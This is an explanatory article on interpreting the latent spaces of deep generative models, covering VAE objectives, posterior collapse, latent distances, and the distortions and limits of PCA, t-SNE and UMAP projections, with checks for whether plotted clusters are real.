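# Interpreting deep generative models by visualising their latent spaces

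## Latent spaces, generative models and the questions a plot is asked

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns from examples to produce new items of the same kind, such as images, sentences or molecules. It represents each item as a list of numbers called a latent vector, and the space of all such vectors is the model's latent space. Similar items tend to lie near each other in this space, so researchers plot the vectors, look for groups, move from one point to another and turn the points back into images or text. They hope to learn how the data are structured or what the model has learned from them.

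Handwritten digits are the usual first example. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of them, has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE) and trained one on MNIST with a latent space of two numbers. Its encoder turns the 784 pixel values into a position on a plane, and its decoder turns any position on the plane into 784 pixel values. Kingma and Welling took a grid of positions, spaced more tightly where latent vectors are more probable, decoded each one and printed the resulting image at its place in the grid. The digits change gradually from one shape to another across the sheet. Almost none of these images are in MNIST, because the decoder produces an image for every position, whether or not the encoder maps a real digit there.

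Two latent numbers can capture little detail, so most models use more, and the plotted plane is then no longer the latent space itself. The tutorial *Training Latent Variable Models with Auto-encoding Variational Bayes* (2022) fits a VAE with twenty latent numbers to the same digits and plots the latent space in two dimensions using t-SNE, a projection method covered in the next section. The figure also marks the location of each digit class. The model was not trained on these labels, so any grouping by digit comes from the images alone.

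### The VAE objective

A plain autoencoder has one training goal, to reproduce its input. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the weakness of this: nothing stops the latent vectors from collapsing into isolated clusters with large empty regions between them, and a point from an empty region decodes to nonsense. The VAE's remedy is to make the encoder vague on purpose. For each image the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent coordinate, and the decoder receives a random draw, z = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. Training then maximises

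$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

Here x is the image, q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for that image, p(x|z) is the decoder's distribution over images, and p(z) is the prior, a fixed distribution that is usually Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in each coordinate.

The left-hand term measures reconstruction. Draw a latent vector for the image, decode it, and compute how probable the original image is under the result. A good copy scores high. The right-hand term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and it penalises the encoder for straying from the prior. With Gaussians it has a simple form:

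$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j (\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2)$$

A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image incurs no penalty, but it gives the decoder no information about the image, since the decoder gets the same noise whatever the image was. A coordinate that puts an image at μ = 2 with σ = 0.1 incurs a penalty of about 3.8 nats (a nat is roughly 1.44 bits). Training keeps a coordinate that precise only if the gain in reconstruction outweighs the penalty.

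The weight β sets the trade-off between reconstruction and the KL term. The original VAE has β = 1, and models with a larger value are called β-VAEs. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) explain in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* that a larger β makes the distributions of different images overlap, so that a point drawn from one image's distribution could easily have come from another's. These mix-ups hurt reconstruction least when the overlapping images look alike, and training therefore places similar images close together. This is the main reason why nearness in a VAE plot means anything. But the reconstruction term determines which images count as similar, often by comparing them pixel by pixel, and its measure can differ a good deal from a person's judgement.

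Burgess and colleagues demonstrated the effect on simple images of a blurred spot on a black canvas, which varied only in the spot's horizontal and vertical position. A standard VAE (β = 1) spread those two quantities over four latent coordinates, while a VAE with β = 150 used two. They then made traversals by moving one coordinate from −3 to 3 with the others fixed and decoding each step. In the β = 150 model, small steps moved the spot a little. Most steps in the standard VAE did the same, but at some places a tiny step made the spot jump, and near those jumps some of the decoded pictures were poor or contained two spots.

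The price of a high β is detail. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) shows where the loss comes from by splitting the KL term, averaged over the data, in two:

$$\mathbb{E}[D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))] = I(x;z) + D_{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z))$$

The term I(x;z) is the mutual information between image and latent vector, which measures how much the vector reveals about the image. The remaining divergence measures how far the pooled distribution of all latent vectors is from the prior. A high β reduces both terms, so the pooled distribution moves closer to the prior, whose coordinates are independent of each other, and the vectors carry less information about individual images. A high β can therefore produce both a neat plot and blurry reconstructions, so anyone reading a VAE plot needs to know the β used in training.

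### Where the latent vectors lie in other models

In the strict sense described by Schaerf (2025) in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, "latent space" means the space at a model's bottleneck, the narrow layer where the representation is most compact. People also use the term loosely for the activations of any layer. The two senses differ little for a VAE, but researchers working with the other model families have to choose between them.

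A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator that turns random vectors into images and a discriminator that learns to tell those images from real ones. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, the best-studied design, which has several representations that could be treated as the latent. An eight-layer network maps a random input z of 512 numbers to an intermediate vector w of the same size. From w the model computes "styles", which rescale and shift the features at each of the generator's 18 layers. Separate noise inputs determine incidental details such as the placement of individual hairs.

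Straight lines and distances mean different things in a plot of z and a plot of w, even though both spaces belong to one model. The input z has to follow a fixed distribution, and Karras and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a training set that contains no long-haired men. The map from z to images then has to bend so that no region of the input space is left over for the missing combination. The vector w does not have to follow a fixed distribution, and the learned step from z to w can undo much of the bending. A basic GAN also has no encoder, so a plot of its latent vectors shows generated images by default, and a researcher has to add a component to place a real photograph on it.

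The latent vector is harder to identify in a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise and makes an image by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up over many steps. One candidate is the starting noise. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, note that with deterministic sampling the starting noise determines the image, and that blends of two noise vectors give images that vary smoothly between the two endpoints. Schaerf is more sceptical. In her tests, nearby noise vectors gave somewhat similar images, but moving further soon produced a quite different picture, and the noise affected only the composition.

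Another candidate is h-space, the bottleneck activations of the denoising network, collected at every step. Haas and colleagues swapped these activations between two generated portraits while holding the noise fixed. This exchanged high-level traits such as gender but left the backgrounds unchanged. So h-space holds most of the high-level content but doesn't fully determine the image, partly because the network has connections that carry information around the bottleneck. Schaerf inserted the activations of one image into the generation of another, one layer at a time, and found structure, content and surface detail in different layers. The layers responsible for each varied from model to model.

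Latent diffusion, described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), uses an autoencoder to shrink an image to a smaller grid of numbers, runs diffusion on that grid, and then decodes the result into pixels. Accounts of this latent space conflict. *The Latent Space*, a survey by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes the latent spaces of visual generators as relatively smooth, with sensible pictures along the line between two points. Schaerf rates the compressed grid as neither dense nor smooth nor organised, and compares decoding it to unpacking a JPEG file. Her ratings rest on example images rather than a large measurement, but the design gives them some support, since Rombach and colleagues deliberately apply only a slight KL penalty, which is what organises a VAE's space. Intuitions from the digit sheet probably need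 checking before they are applied to this grid.

A language model has no single latent space either. Yu and colleagues define its latent space as the family of its hidden-state spaces. Each token (a word or piece of a word) has a vector at each layer, and a text traces a path through these spaces. Training rewards the model for predicting the next token correctly and puts no explicit constraint on the geometry. Anyone who plots these vectors has to pick a layer and a token position, or average over several. The model also has no decoder that turns the chosen vector back into the text it came from, because it outputs a set of probabilities for the next token. Some researchers therefore join a VAE to a language model, so that one vector represents a whole sentence and can be decoded back into a sentence. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) covers several such designs and examines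 their spaces by visualisation, traversal, interpolation and vector arithmetic, much as others do for images.

### Static figures and visual analytics

In a printed scatterplot, the author has already chosen the vectors, projection, colours and examples. A reader who notices an odd point between two groups cannot find out what it is. In visual analytics, a person analyses data using linked interactive displays together with computation. *VA + Embeddings STAR* (Huang, Witschard and colleagues, 2023), a survey with 122 entries, describes this as a pipeline in which computational and visual modules exchange results. For instance, selecting a group on screen can trigger a new calculation whose result appears in the next view.

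Exploring a generative model takes more than a clickable projection. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *LatentGandr* that a projection maps many dimensions to two, while a person exploring a generator needs to turn a choice on a flat screen into a full latent vector that the model can decode. One slider per coordinate would work in principle, but StyleGAN2 would need 512 of them. Their tool divides the latent space into neighbourhoods and finds a few directions of variation within each. The user picks a neighbourhood from an overview graph, browses grids of images decoded along its directions, and compares the generated picture with a target.

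Static plots are still common, and the visual analytics paper *LatentFlow* (2026) calls scatterplots the dominant form for such data. It contributes a flow diagram of how molecules move between clusters from one layer or state of a network to another, which a single scatterplot cannot show.

### What researchers looked for: the 2019 survey

*Latent Space Cartography* (Liu, Jun and colleagues, 2019) is the most useful record of how people interpreted latent spaces before diffusion models became dominant. It covers a sample of 78 papers from a preprint archive, 44 from machine learning and computer vision, 27 from language processing and 7 from sciences such as astronomy and biology. Of the latent spaces in these papers, 54 came from generative models and 24 were word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words.

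Liu and colleagues found three goals of interpretation: evaluating a model, explaining it and understanding the data. They also counted the six most common tasks.

| Task | Generative models (of 54) | Word embeddings (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| View reconstructed or generated examples | 31 | – |
| Visualise the distribution of vectors | 20 | 7 |
| View interpolations between two points | 18 | – |
| Examine nearest neighbours | 6 | 10 |
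| Do arithmetic with attribute vectors | 3 | 10 |
| Compare similarities with human ratings | – | 13 |

A dash means that the survey gives no count. The contrast is partly due to word embeddings having no decoder, so there is nothing to reconstruct. For generative models, much of the interpretation consisted of looking at outputs. Only 20 of the 54 cases involved a picture of the whole space, and these pictures were typically static and ad hoc. Because Liu and colleagues drew a subset from a far larger literature, the counts are a better guide to which practices were more common than to how common each one was. They also complained that papers routinely attached a meaning to a direction without assessing how strong the relationship was, and they built an interactive system for assessing it. Its case studies are covered in the discussion of directions below.

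### Data, generative model or classifier

The survey's goals distinguish explaining the data from explaining the model. A plot could also be used to explain a classifier, a network that assigns labels and may be unrelated to the model whose latent space is plotted.

If the 4s overlap the 9s in a plot of encoded digits, viewers might draw different conclusions about the data, the model or a system that reads digits, and each conclusion needs its own check. One viewer might conclude that people write the two digits alike, which can be checked by looking at the handwriting. Another might conclude that this particular VAE fails to separate them, perhaps because it has too few coordinates or too high a β, which can be checked by retraining it with other settings. An engineer with a digit-reading system might take the overlap as a warning that the system will confuse 4s with 9s, which can be checked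 by running its classifier on some of each.

Burgess and colleagues give examples of latent codes whose structure differs from that of the data. They trained a simplified model to redraw white shapes that varied in position, scale, shape and rotation, and gradually raised the amount of information its latent code could carry. At 3.1 nats the copies preserved only position. Scale had appeared by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. A plot of the 3.1-nat code would show no grouping by shape, so a reader might wrongly infer that the shapes in the data were all alike. With the blurred spot, a reader could make the opposite error and take the jumps in the standard VAE's traversals for breaks in the data. The jumps come from the model, since the spot's position varies continuously.

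A plot of a VAE's latent space usually reveals less about a classifier than about the VAE itself. If the classifier takes latent vectors as input, which Liu and colleagues list as a common use of latent spaces, the plot at least shows those inputs. A classifier that takes pixels has its own parameters and internal layers, and does not use the VAE's vectors. A researcher can still use the VAE as a generative proxy by decoding points and running the classifier on the resulting images. The labels are evidence about the classifier, but the VAE and the projection determine where the points appear in the plot.

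## Choosing the vectors and projecting them to two dimensions

A researcher who plots encoded images must first choose a vector to represent each image. In a VAE, this can be either the mean μ that the encoder outputs or the random sample that the decoder receives. The means stay the same from one plot to the next, but they can show differences too small for the decoder to use.

Suppose one coordinate has a mean of −0.1 for every 4 and 0.1 for every 9, with σ close to 1. In a plot of the means, the two digits appear as two clean groups because plotting software scales the axis to the data. A plot of draws would show a single cloud, since the noise is five times as large as the gap. *λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) estimates the information that gets through the noise as ½ log(1 + S/σ²), where S is the variance of the means across the data. Here S is 0.01, so the coordinate carries only about 0.005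 nats. Plotting means and draws side by side exposes such cases.

A model with two latent coordinates needs no projection, but it drops detail and may put unlike images on top of each other. Demisse's standard VAE, which had 30 coordinates and was trained on black-and-white MNIST digits, encoded about 23 nats per image. To fit that much into two coordinates, the encoder would have to place each image with a σ of roughly 0.00001, and a decoder is unlikely to learn such fine distinctions. Models with more coordinates keep more of the detail, but projecting their vectors to two dimensions introduces distortion.

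Researchers studying a diffusion model or a language model also have to choose which layer to plot. A plot of one layer is poor evidence about the next, so a claim about the whole model needs plots of several layers.

### Posterior collapse

Some latent coordinates may carry no information. In posterior collapse, the encoder's distribution for a coordinate (its posterior) becomes the same as the prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 whatever the image. The KL penalty is a sum with one term per coordinate, and a coordinate has collapsed if its term, averaged over the data, is near zero.

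A large KL term is weaker evidence that the coordinate is useful. If μ were 2 for every image, the KL term would be at least 2 nats, but the coordinate still wouldn't distinguish one image from another. Researchers therefore also compute the variance of μ across images. Demisse counts a coordinate as active if this variance exceeds 0.01. By that count, the standard VAE used 14 of its 30 coordinates on the digits and 17 of 30 on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Raising β from 1 to 2 cut the counts to 11 and 13. Earlier, *Tackling Over-pruning in Variational Autoencoders* (2017) reported only 30 active coordinates out of 50 on MNIST and found that an inactive coordinate hardly ever becomes active again.

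Demisse attributes collapse to two causes. As σ approaches 1, the reconstruction term's influence on σ can fade faster than the KL term's, especially if the decoder is powerful enough to predict much of an image without the latent vector. The noise also hides part of what the encoder computes, so reconstruction suffers little when the coordinate stops carrying information.

Some collapse is harmless, since a model may have more coordinates than it needs to represent the data. *Estimating the Value-at-Risk by Temporal VAE* (2021) describes this pruning as desirable as long as enough coordinates stay active, although its own model collapsed completely at the start of training on financial returns. A good overall fit doesn't rule out collapse. Demisse compared two models that predicted images almost equally well (3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension) and found that one decoder responded six times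 as strongly to the latent vector as the other.

Collapsed coordinates distort a plot most when it shows draws. Each one is pure noise and adds 2, on average, to the squared distance between any two images, so the digit model's 16 collapsed coordinates add about 32. Its 14 active coordinates would add about 28 for a typical pair if the pooled vectors matched the prior, so more than half of the squared distance would be noise. In a plot of means, the collapsed coordinates add almost nothing because their means all lie near 0.

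### Latent distance and change in the output

Even if every coordinate is active, a short distance in the latent space can correspond to a large change in the output. For example, suppose a toy decoder has two outputs, g(z₁, z₂) = (10z₁, z₂). The latent points (1, 0) and (0, 5) are at distances 1 and 5 from the origin. The decoder maps them to (10, 0) and (0, 5), so the point nearer the origin in a plot of the latent space is twice as far from it in the output.

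The Jacobian J, the matrix of the decoder's partial derivatives, describes this stretching. A small latent step dz changes the output by J dz, and the squared length of that change is dzᵀJᵀJ dz. For the toy decoder,

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A step along z₁ has a hundred times the squared length of an equal step along z₂. A neural decoder usually has a different JᵀJ at every point. The distance between two latent points is the length of the shortest curve that joins them, called a geodesic. Finding it requires searching over curves and adding up the lengths of the small steps along each one.

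The choice of distance affects whether a finding holds after retraining. A second model could store 10z₁ where the first stored z₁ and divide it by 10 in its decoder, producing the same outputs from differently spaced vectors. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, prove that geodesic distances agree between models that generate the same distribution. The main condition is that the decoder never maps two latent points to the same output. Straight-line distances have this guarantee only if the decoded surface has no curvature.

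Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models from different random starts and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. The geodesic distances varied less across models, relative to their average, than the straight-line distances did. This held for a model of three MNIST digit classes and for a VAE of celebrity faces, although the face decoder was not guaranteed to meet the main condition.

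The method takes a lot of computation because each geodesic requires a separate optimisation, and Syrota and colleagues trained eight decoders per model to allow for uncertainty. JᵀJ also measures change in pixels unless the researcher supplies another measure. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) points out that any flaws in the chosen output distance carry over to the result. For example, using an ordinary classifier's internal features instead of pixels makes the result sensitive to the same tiny, meaningless changes as the classifier. A simple precaution is to decode some pairs of points that are close together in the latent space and some that are far apart, and compare the images.

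### PCA

To plot latent vectors with more than two coordinates, the researcher needs a projection, and principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest. PCA subtracts the average vector and computes how the coordinates vary together. It then finds the direction of greatest variance, and the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and plots each vector's position along these two directions. No other orthogonal projection onto a plane keeps more of the variance. Because PCA only leaves directions out, two points are at least as far apart in the latent space as they are in the plot, but points that coincide in the plot may still be far apart along an omitted direction.

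The amount of variance that a two-dimensional PCA plot omits depends on the data. In the review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) found that the first two components held 49.1% of the variance in gene measurements from mouse brain cells, but only 6.6% for vectors of Wikipedia paragraphs and 5.8% for human genotypes. Some people who overlapped in the genotype plot were clearly separate along the third component.

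PCA is of little help with a well-regularised VAE, because the KL term pushes the pooled latent vectors towards a distribution with the same variance in every direction. If the vectors matched that distribution exactly in a model with 30 latent coordinates, the first two components would hold about 7% of their variance, no more than any other two. The differences that matter to the researcher may not lie along those components.

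### t-SNE

Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced a method that gives up on most distances and tries to keep neighbours together. It starts by turning the distances from each point i into affinities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

Here σᵢ is the width of the point's neighbourhood and is unrelated to the encoder's σ. The user sets a perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the algorithm chooses σᵢ to match it. If a point gave equal affinity to 30 others and none to the rest, its perplexity would be 30. The width is smaller in crowded regions than in sparse ones, so a tight group and a loose group can appear the same size in the plot.

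The algorithm then averages the two directions, so that p_ij = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n for n points, and defines a matching quantity for positions y on the plane:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \|y_k - y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

This function falls off more slowly with distance than the Gaussian used for p. Points that were only moderately far apart can thus move well away from each other, which relieves crowding on the plane. Finally the algorithm moves the points step by step to reduce the loss

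$$KL(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

A pair with a large p and a small q adds a lot to this sum, so the loss strongly penalises placing neighbours far apart. Pairs with a small p add little wherever their points end up, so the loss only weakly constrains how distant groups are arranged. The loss has many local minima, so the result depends on the starting positions.

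### UMAP

UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) introduced, starts from a graph that links each point to its k nearest neighbours. If d is the distance from point i to a neighbour j, the link has the weight

$$v_{j|i} = \exp\left(-\frac{d - \rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour and σᵢ is again a width fitted to each point. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. UMAP merges the weights of the two directions as v + v′ − vv′, so that two weights of 0.5 become 0.75. On the plane it gives two points at distance d the similarity 1/(1 + a d^{2b}), where the constants a and b control how tightly points may pack, and it reduces the cross-entropy between the weights and the similarities. As Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray (2021) explain in their tutorial on the method, it saves time through negative sampling: it pulls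 linked points together and pushes each of them away from only a few randomly chosen others.

UMAP's graph has a more elaborate mathematical motivation than t-SNE's affinities, but this seems to matter little for the picture. According to de Bodt and colleagues, the main difference is that UMAP attracts neighbours more strongly relative to repulsion, which makes its clusters smaller and denser. Wide gaps between clusters in a UMAP plot are therefore partly a product of the method.

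The review also used four data sets to measure how well the methods preserve local and global structure. It scored local quality as the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours that were still among its ten nearest in the plot, and global quality as the correlation between original and plotted distances. t-SNE had the highest local quality, while PCA and multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve all distances, had the highest global quality.

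In data from developing brain tissue, where cells change gradually, t-SNE and UMAP showed separate clusters instead of a continuous progression. In the genotype data, a person with parents from two continents could appear inside one population's cluster when they should have appeared between the two.

### The same plot from different data

Two clusters that are well separated in a t-SNE plot need not be far apart in the latent space, although a reader will probably assume they are. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show this in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. They measure separation by the silhouette score, which is the average of (b − a)/max(a, b) over all points, where a is a point's average distance to the other members of its cluster and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means the clusters are tight and far apart, and 0 means no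 separation.

Suppose there are two clusters, with a squared distance of 1 between any two points in the same cluster and 9 between any two points in different clusters. Now add 100 to every squared distance. Points with these new distances exist if the space has enough dimensions.

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a cluster | 1 | 101 |
| Squared distance between clusters | 9 | 109 |
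| Distance within a cluster | 1 | 10.05 |
| Distance between clusters | 3 | 10.44 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |

In the formula for p_{j|i}, the shift multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(−100/2σᵢ²), so the factor cancels. With σᵢ = 2, for instance, a point's affinity to a member of its own cluster is about 2.7 times its affinity to a member of the other cluster, both before and after the shift. Since the shift doesn't change the affinities at any given width, it doesn't change which width matches the chosen perplexity either. t-SNE uses only these affinities from the data, so its possible plots are the same for both data sets.

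By the general theorem, for any data set with a silhouette score s and any fraction ε between 0 and 1, there is a counterpart with a score of εs and the same set of t-SNE plots at every perplexity. A plot here means any arrangement at which the algorithm could come to rest. Researchers who work with single-cell gene measurements dispute how far to trust these plots. Bergam and colleagues built a counterpart for a standard data set of such measurements, and the two plots were hard to tell apart.

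The shift does keep the order of the distances. In the example, every point is still closer to its own cluster than to the other one. A reader of the plot would assign the points to the correct clusters and misjudge only how far apart the clusters are.

Another theorem gives more reason to doubt that the groups in a t-SNE plot exist in the data. For any two plots that t-SNE can produce from n points, there are two data sets that produce them and whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. The proof uses points that are all almost equally far from each other, so tiny differences determine which points count as neighbours. Bergam and colleagues changed the distances between 200 equidistant points by no more than 1% and obtained strikingly different plots.

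Both proofs allow the data to have up to n − 1 dimensions. Ten thousand vectors in a 30-dimensional latent space cannot all be nearly equidistant, so the most extreme cases don't arise there. Vectors from StyleGAN's 512-dimensional latent space and the wide layers of language models come closer to being equidistant, because distances tend to become more alike as dimensions increase. Reducing the data with PCA first breaks the exact invariance but doesn't reliably solve the problem. In the paper's tests on 100-dimensional data, inputs with very different silhouette scores still gave similar plots after this step.

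t-SNE distorts outliers differently, by placing them too close to the other points. Each point's affinities sum to 1, however remote the point is, so other points always pull an outlier in. Bergam and colleagues prove that with many points, the gap between an outlier and the rest of the plot cannot exceed about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest (or 3.3 plot units, if that diameter is below 1). In practice, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times the diameter. In a sample of 5,050 users of a financial service, PCA kept most of the 50 fraudulent users apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the others. A t-SNE plot is therefore a poor way to look for images that a model encodes as highly unusual.

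Adding a single point can also distort a plot. In one experiment, researchers drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one at the overall average. The added point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot but not from the PCA plot. When an average latent vector is added as a landmark, comparing the plot with one made without it can show whether the landmark has changed the picture.

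UMAP had related faults in their experiments. Its plots of the gene data and the impostor dataset looked alike, though the clusters changed position, and it placed outliers deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE tended to leave them at the edge. But UMAP was less sensitive than t-SNE to a single added point. The theorems cover only t-SNE.

### Guarantees for well-separated clusters

Earlier theory supports t-SNE for data with strong clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that it recovers well-separated clusters in its opening phase, when it temporarily exaggerates the attraction between neighbours. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) gave general conditions in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* under which the plot is very likely to show every cluster separately. The clusters must be roughly spherical and well separated, and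 none may be smaller than a tenth of the average size. Arora and colleagues also proved that t-SNE recovers part of the structure in some cases that don't meet these conditions.

These results show that strong clusters in the latent space lead to clusters in the plot. A reader who has only the plot must infer the latent clusters from the plotted ones, which the theorems of 2025 show to be unsafe. The guarantees are more useful when a t-SNE plot shows no groups, because large, round, widely separated clusters are then improbable. Weaker or oddly shaped clusters may well still exist, and Bergam and colleagues cite tests in which t-SNE failed to show the known clusters of real data sets.

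### How much a plane can hold

It would be natural to hope for a better projection without these faults. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, show that no method can always succeed. They represent the data as a graph in which links join neighbours. A plot preserves the graph if there is some radius r such that all neighbours lie closer than r and all non-neighbours are at least αr apart, where a smaller α allows more overlap. For all but a vanishing share of graphs with n points, the number of dimensions has to be at least

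$$\frac{\log n - 2\log 2}{2\log(8/\alpha)}$$

The number of dimensions required grows with n, so no fixed number is enough. Similar bounds apply to sparse graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours, and to typical graphs with distinct clusters.

However, the bound grows slowly with the number of points. The theorem's definition of dimension counts a plane as 3, and with α = 1 the bound passes 3 only at about a million points. The paper gives much stronger bounds for ordinary Euclidean space, where recovering every link exactly takes a number of dimensions proportional to n for most graphs. But most graphs have about half of all possible links, placed almost at random. In a latent space, neighbours of neighbours are often neighbours too, and graphs with that kind of order, such as chains and tightly knit groups, can fit into few dimensions. The theorem is a good reason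 to expect some false neighbours in a plot, but it doesn't give an estimate of how many a particular plot contains.

### Repeated runs and ensembles

The easiest way to check a projection is to run it again with another random seed. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI tools that write medical notes, used UMAP to group its findings and obtained 17, 20 and 21 clusters from three seeds. The groupings had an average adjusted Rand index of 0.727, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The number of clusters varied more with the settings, from 17 to 54 across 24 combinations. Even two runs with the same seed can differ slightly, because common UMAP programs update points in parallel (*ScaleMAP*, 2026).

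Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, studied up to 1,000 UMAP runs on each of 31 data sets. Stability varied widely. For a set of nested circles in three dimensions, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. To address this, they rotate and scale the plots to match each other, then take the median position of each point. They also draw an ellipse around each point that covers most of its positions, to show which parts of the picture move between runs.

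Their other example shows the weakness of the method. They drew points from a single three-dimensional Gaussian, which has no clusters, and UMAP produced patches of high and low density that hardly changed over 1,000 runs. The patches came from chance irregularities in the sample, and they recurred because every run used the same sample. Agreement between runs therefore isn't evidence that a pattern is more than an accident of the sample. *ibUMAP* (2026), which measures how many of a point's 15 nearest neighbours stay the same between runs, likewise warns that agreement doesn't mean a projection is faithful to the original data.

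To catch patterns that are stable but false, Nylund and colleagues add noise to the data or leave out some of the points before each run. Noise of 1% to 5% weakened the false patterns without much effect on the usual quality measures. Stronger noise damaged local detail, though it often improved the large-scale layout. A small group that disappears under strong noise may therefore still be real.

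The latent vectors stay the same across these projection runs, but they would change if someone trained the model again. When Syrota and colleagues trained a model twice on gene measurements, the clusters looked similar but their positions relative to each other changed considerably. To support a claim about which clusters lie near each other, researchers need to compare several trained models as well as several projections.

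### Measures taken in the original space

Other checks compare each point's nearest neighbours in the plot with its nearest neighbours in the latent space. Precision is the share of plotted neighbours that are also latent neighbours, and it is low when the projection creates many false neighbours. Recall is the share of latent neighbours that are still neighbours in the plot, and it is low when the projection separates many of them. The two numbers are equal if both lists of neighbours have the same length, so telling these errors apart requires lists of different lengths or related measures such as trustworthiness and continuity. Trustworthiness penalises a false neighbour more heavily the further away it was in the latent space, and continuity penalises a lost neighbour more heavily the further away it is in the plot.

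De Bodt and colleagues point out that there is no agreed score above which a plot is good enough, because nobody knows the best possible score for a given data set. Quality can also vary within a plot, and an average score may hide a region where most neighbours are false. Colouring each point by its own precision makes such regions visible.

When a plot doesn't show the groups a researcher expects, such as one per digit, the cause may be the vectors or the projection. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) distinguishes the two by examining the neighbour graph that t-SNE or UMAP builds before it places any points. It scores the graph on precision, the share of a point's link weight that goes to points with the same label, and recall, which measures how many of the points with that label it links to. If the graph already mixes the labels, later steps can't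 be expected to separate them, and the researcher should change the number of neighbours or re-examine the vectors. If the graph separates the labels but the plot doesn't, the problem is in the placement. The method needs labels, and a low score can also mean that the labels don't match the structure of the data.

The additive shift does not change the neighbour lists, because adding 100 to all squared distances leaves their order unchanged. A given plot therefore has the same neighbour precision and recall for both data sets in the example. The shift does lower the silhouette score, from 0.67 to 0.04, when the score is computed on the latent vectors instead of the plotted points.

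A low silhouette score can also mislead. If the score were computed on draws from the digit VAE, the 16 collapsed coordinates would add about 32 to the squared distances and lower it from 0.67 to roughly 0.10, although the decoder does not use them. A t-SNE plot would be the better guide in this case, because t-SNE is largely unaffected by such a uniform addition. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that the same invariance that hides weak separation can also filter out noise. It therefore makes sense to remove collapsed coordinates first and compute the score on the means of the rest. The score still depends on straight-line latent distance, so decoding a few pairs from within and across the groups is needed to check whether the separation appears in the output.

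## Deciding whether a cluster is real and what it means

A group of points in a plot suggests that some items in the data belong together. Before relying on it, a researcher needs to find out whether the group also exists among the latent vectors and what its members have in common.

### From a patch of points to a described group

The first step is to run a clustering algorithm on the latent vectors, not on the plotted points, because a projection can split a group that is whole in the original space. *EmbedOR* (2025), which introduces a projection method meant to keep clusters intact, reports that UMAP unnecessarily pulled clusters apart in data on cells from chimpanzee organoids (small lab-grown tissues). A clustering algorithm run on that plot would have counted the pieces as separate groups. De Bodt and colleagues clustered the points of a UMAP plot of Wikipedia paragraphs, but only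 to label regions of the picture, and they warn against using such clusters in further analysis. Some researchers use UMAP to reduce their data to five or ten dimensions and look for clusters there, but de Bodt and colleagues think this practice needs more validation.

The researcher then repeats the clustering with other seeds, algorithms and numbers of clusters. K-means starts from k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until nothing changes. It returns k groups whatever the data look like. Its starting centres are usually random, so a different seed can give a different result, and it favours round groups of similar size. HDBSCAN looks for dense regions and can leave points unassigned, so it tends to make different mistakes. High agreement between the results, measured by the adjusted Rand index, is still weak evidence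 that the clusters are real, because k-means with k = 2 will cut a single elongated cloud across the middle on nearly every run.

If clustering the raw data gives the same groups as the latent space, the model did not create them. A group that appears only in the latent space is harder to judge. It may be real but hidden in the raw data by irrelevant variation that the model removed. For example, shifting a picture of a digit slightly can change many of its pixels. The model may also have created the group, in which case a second model trained from a different random start might not reproduce it.

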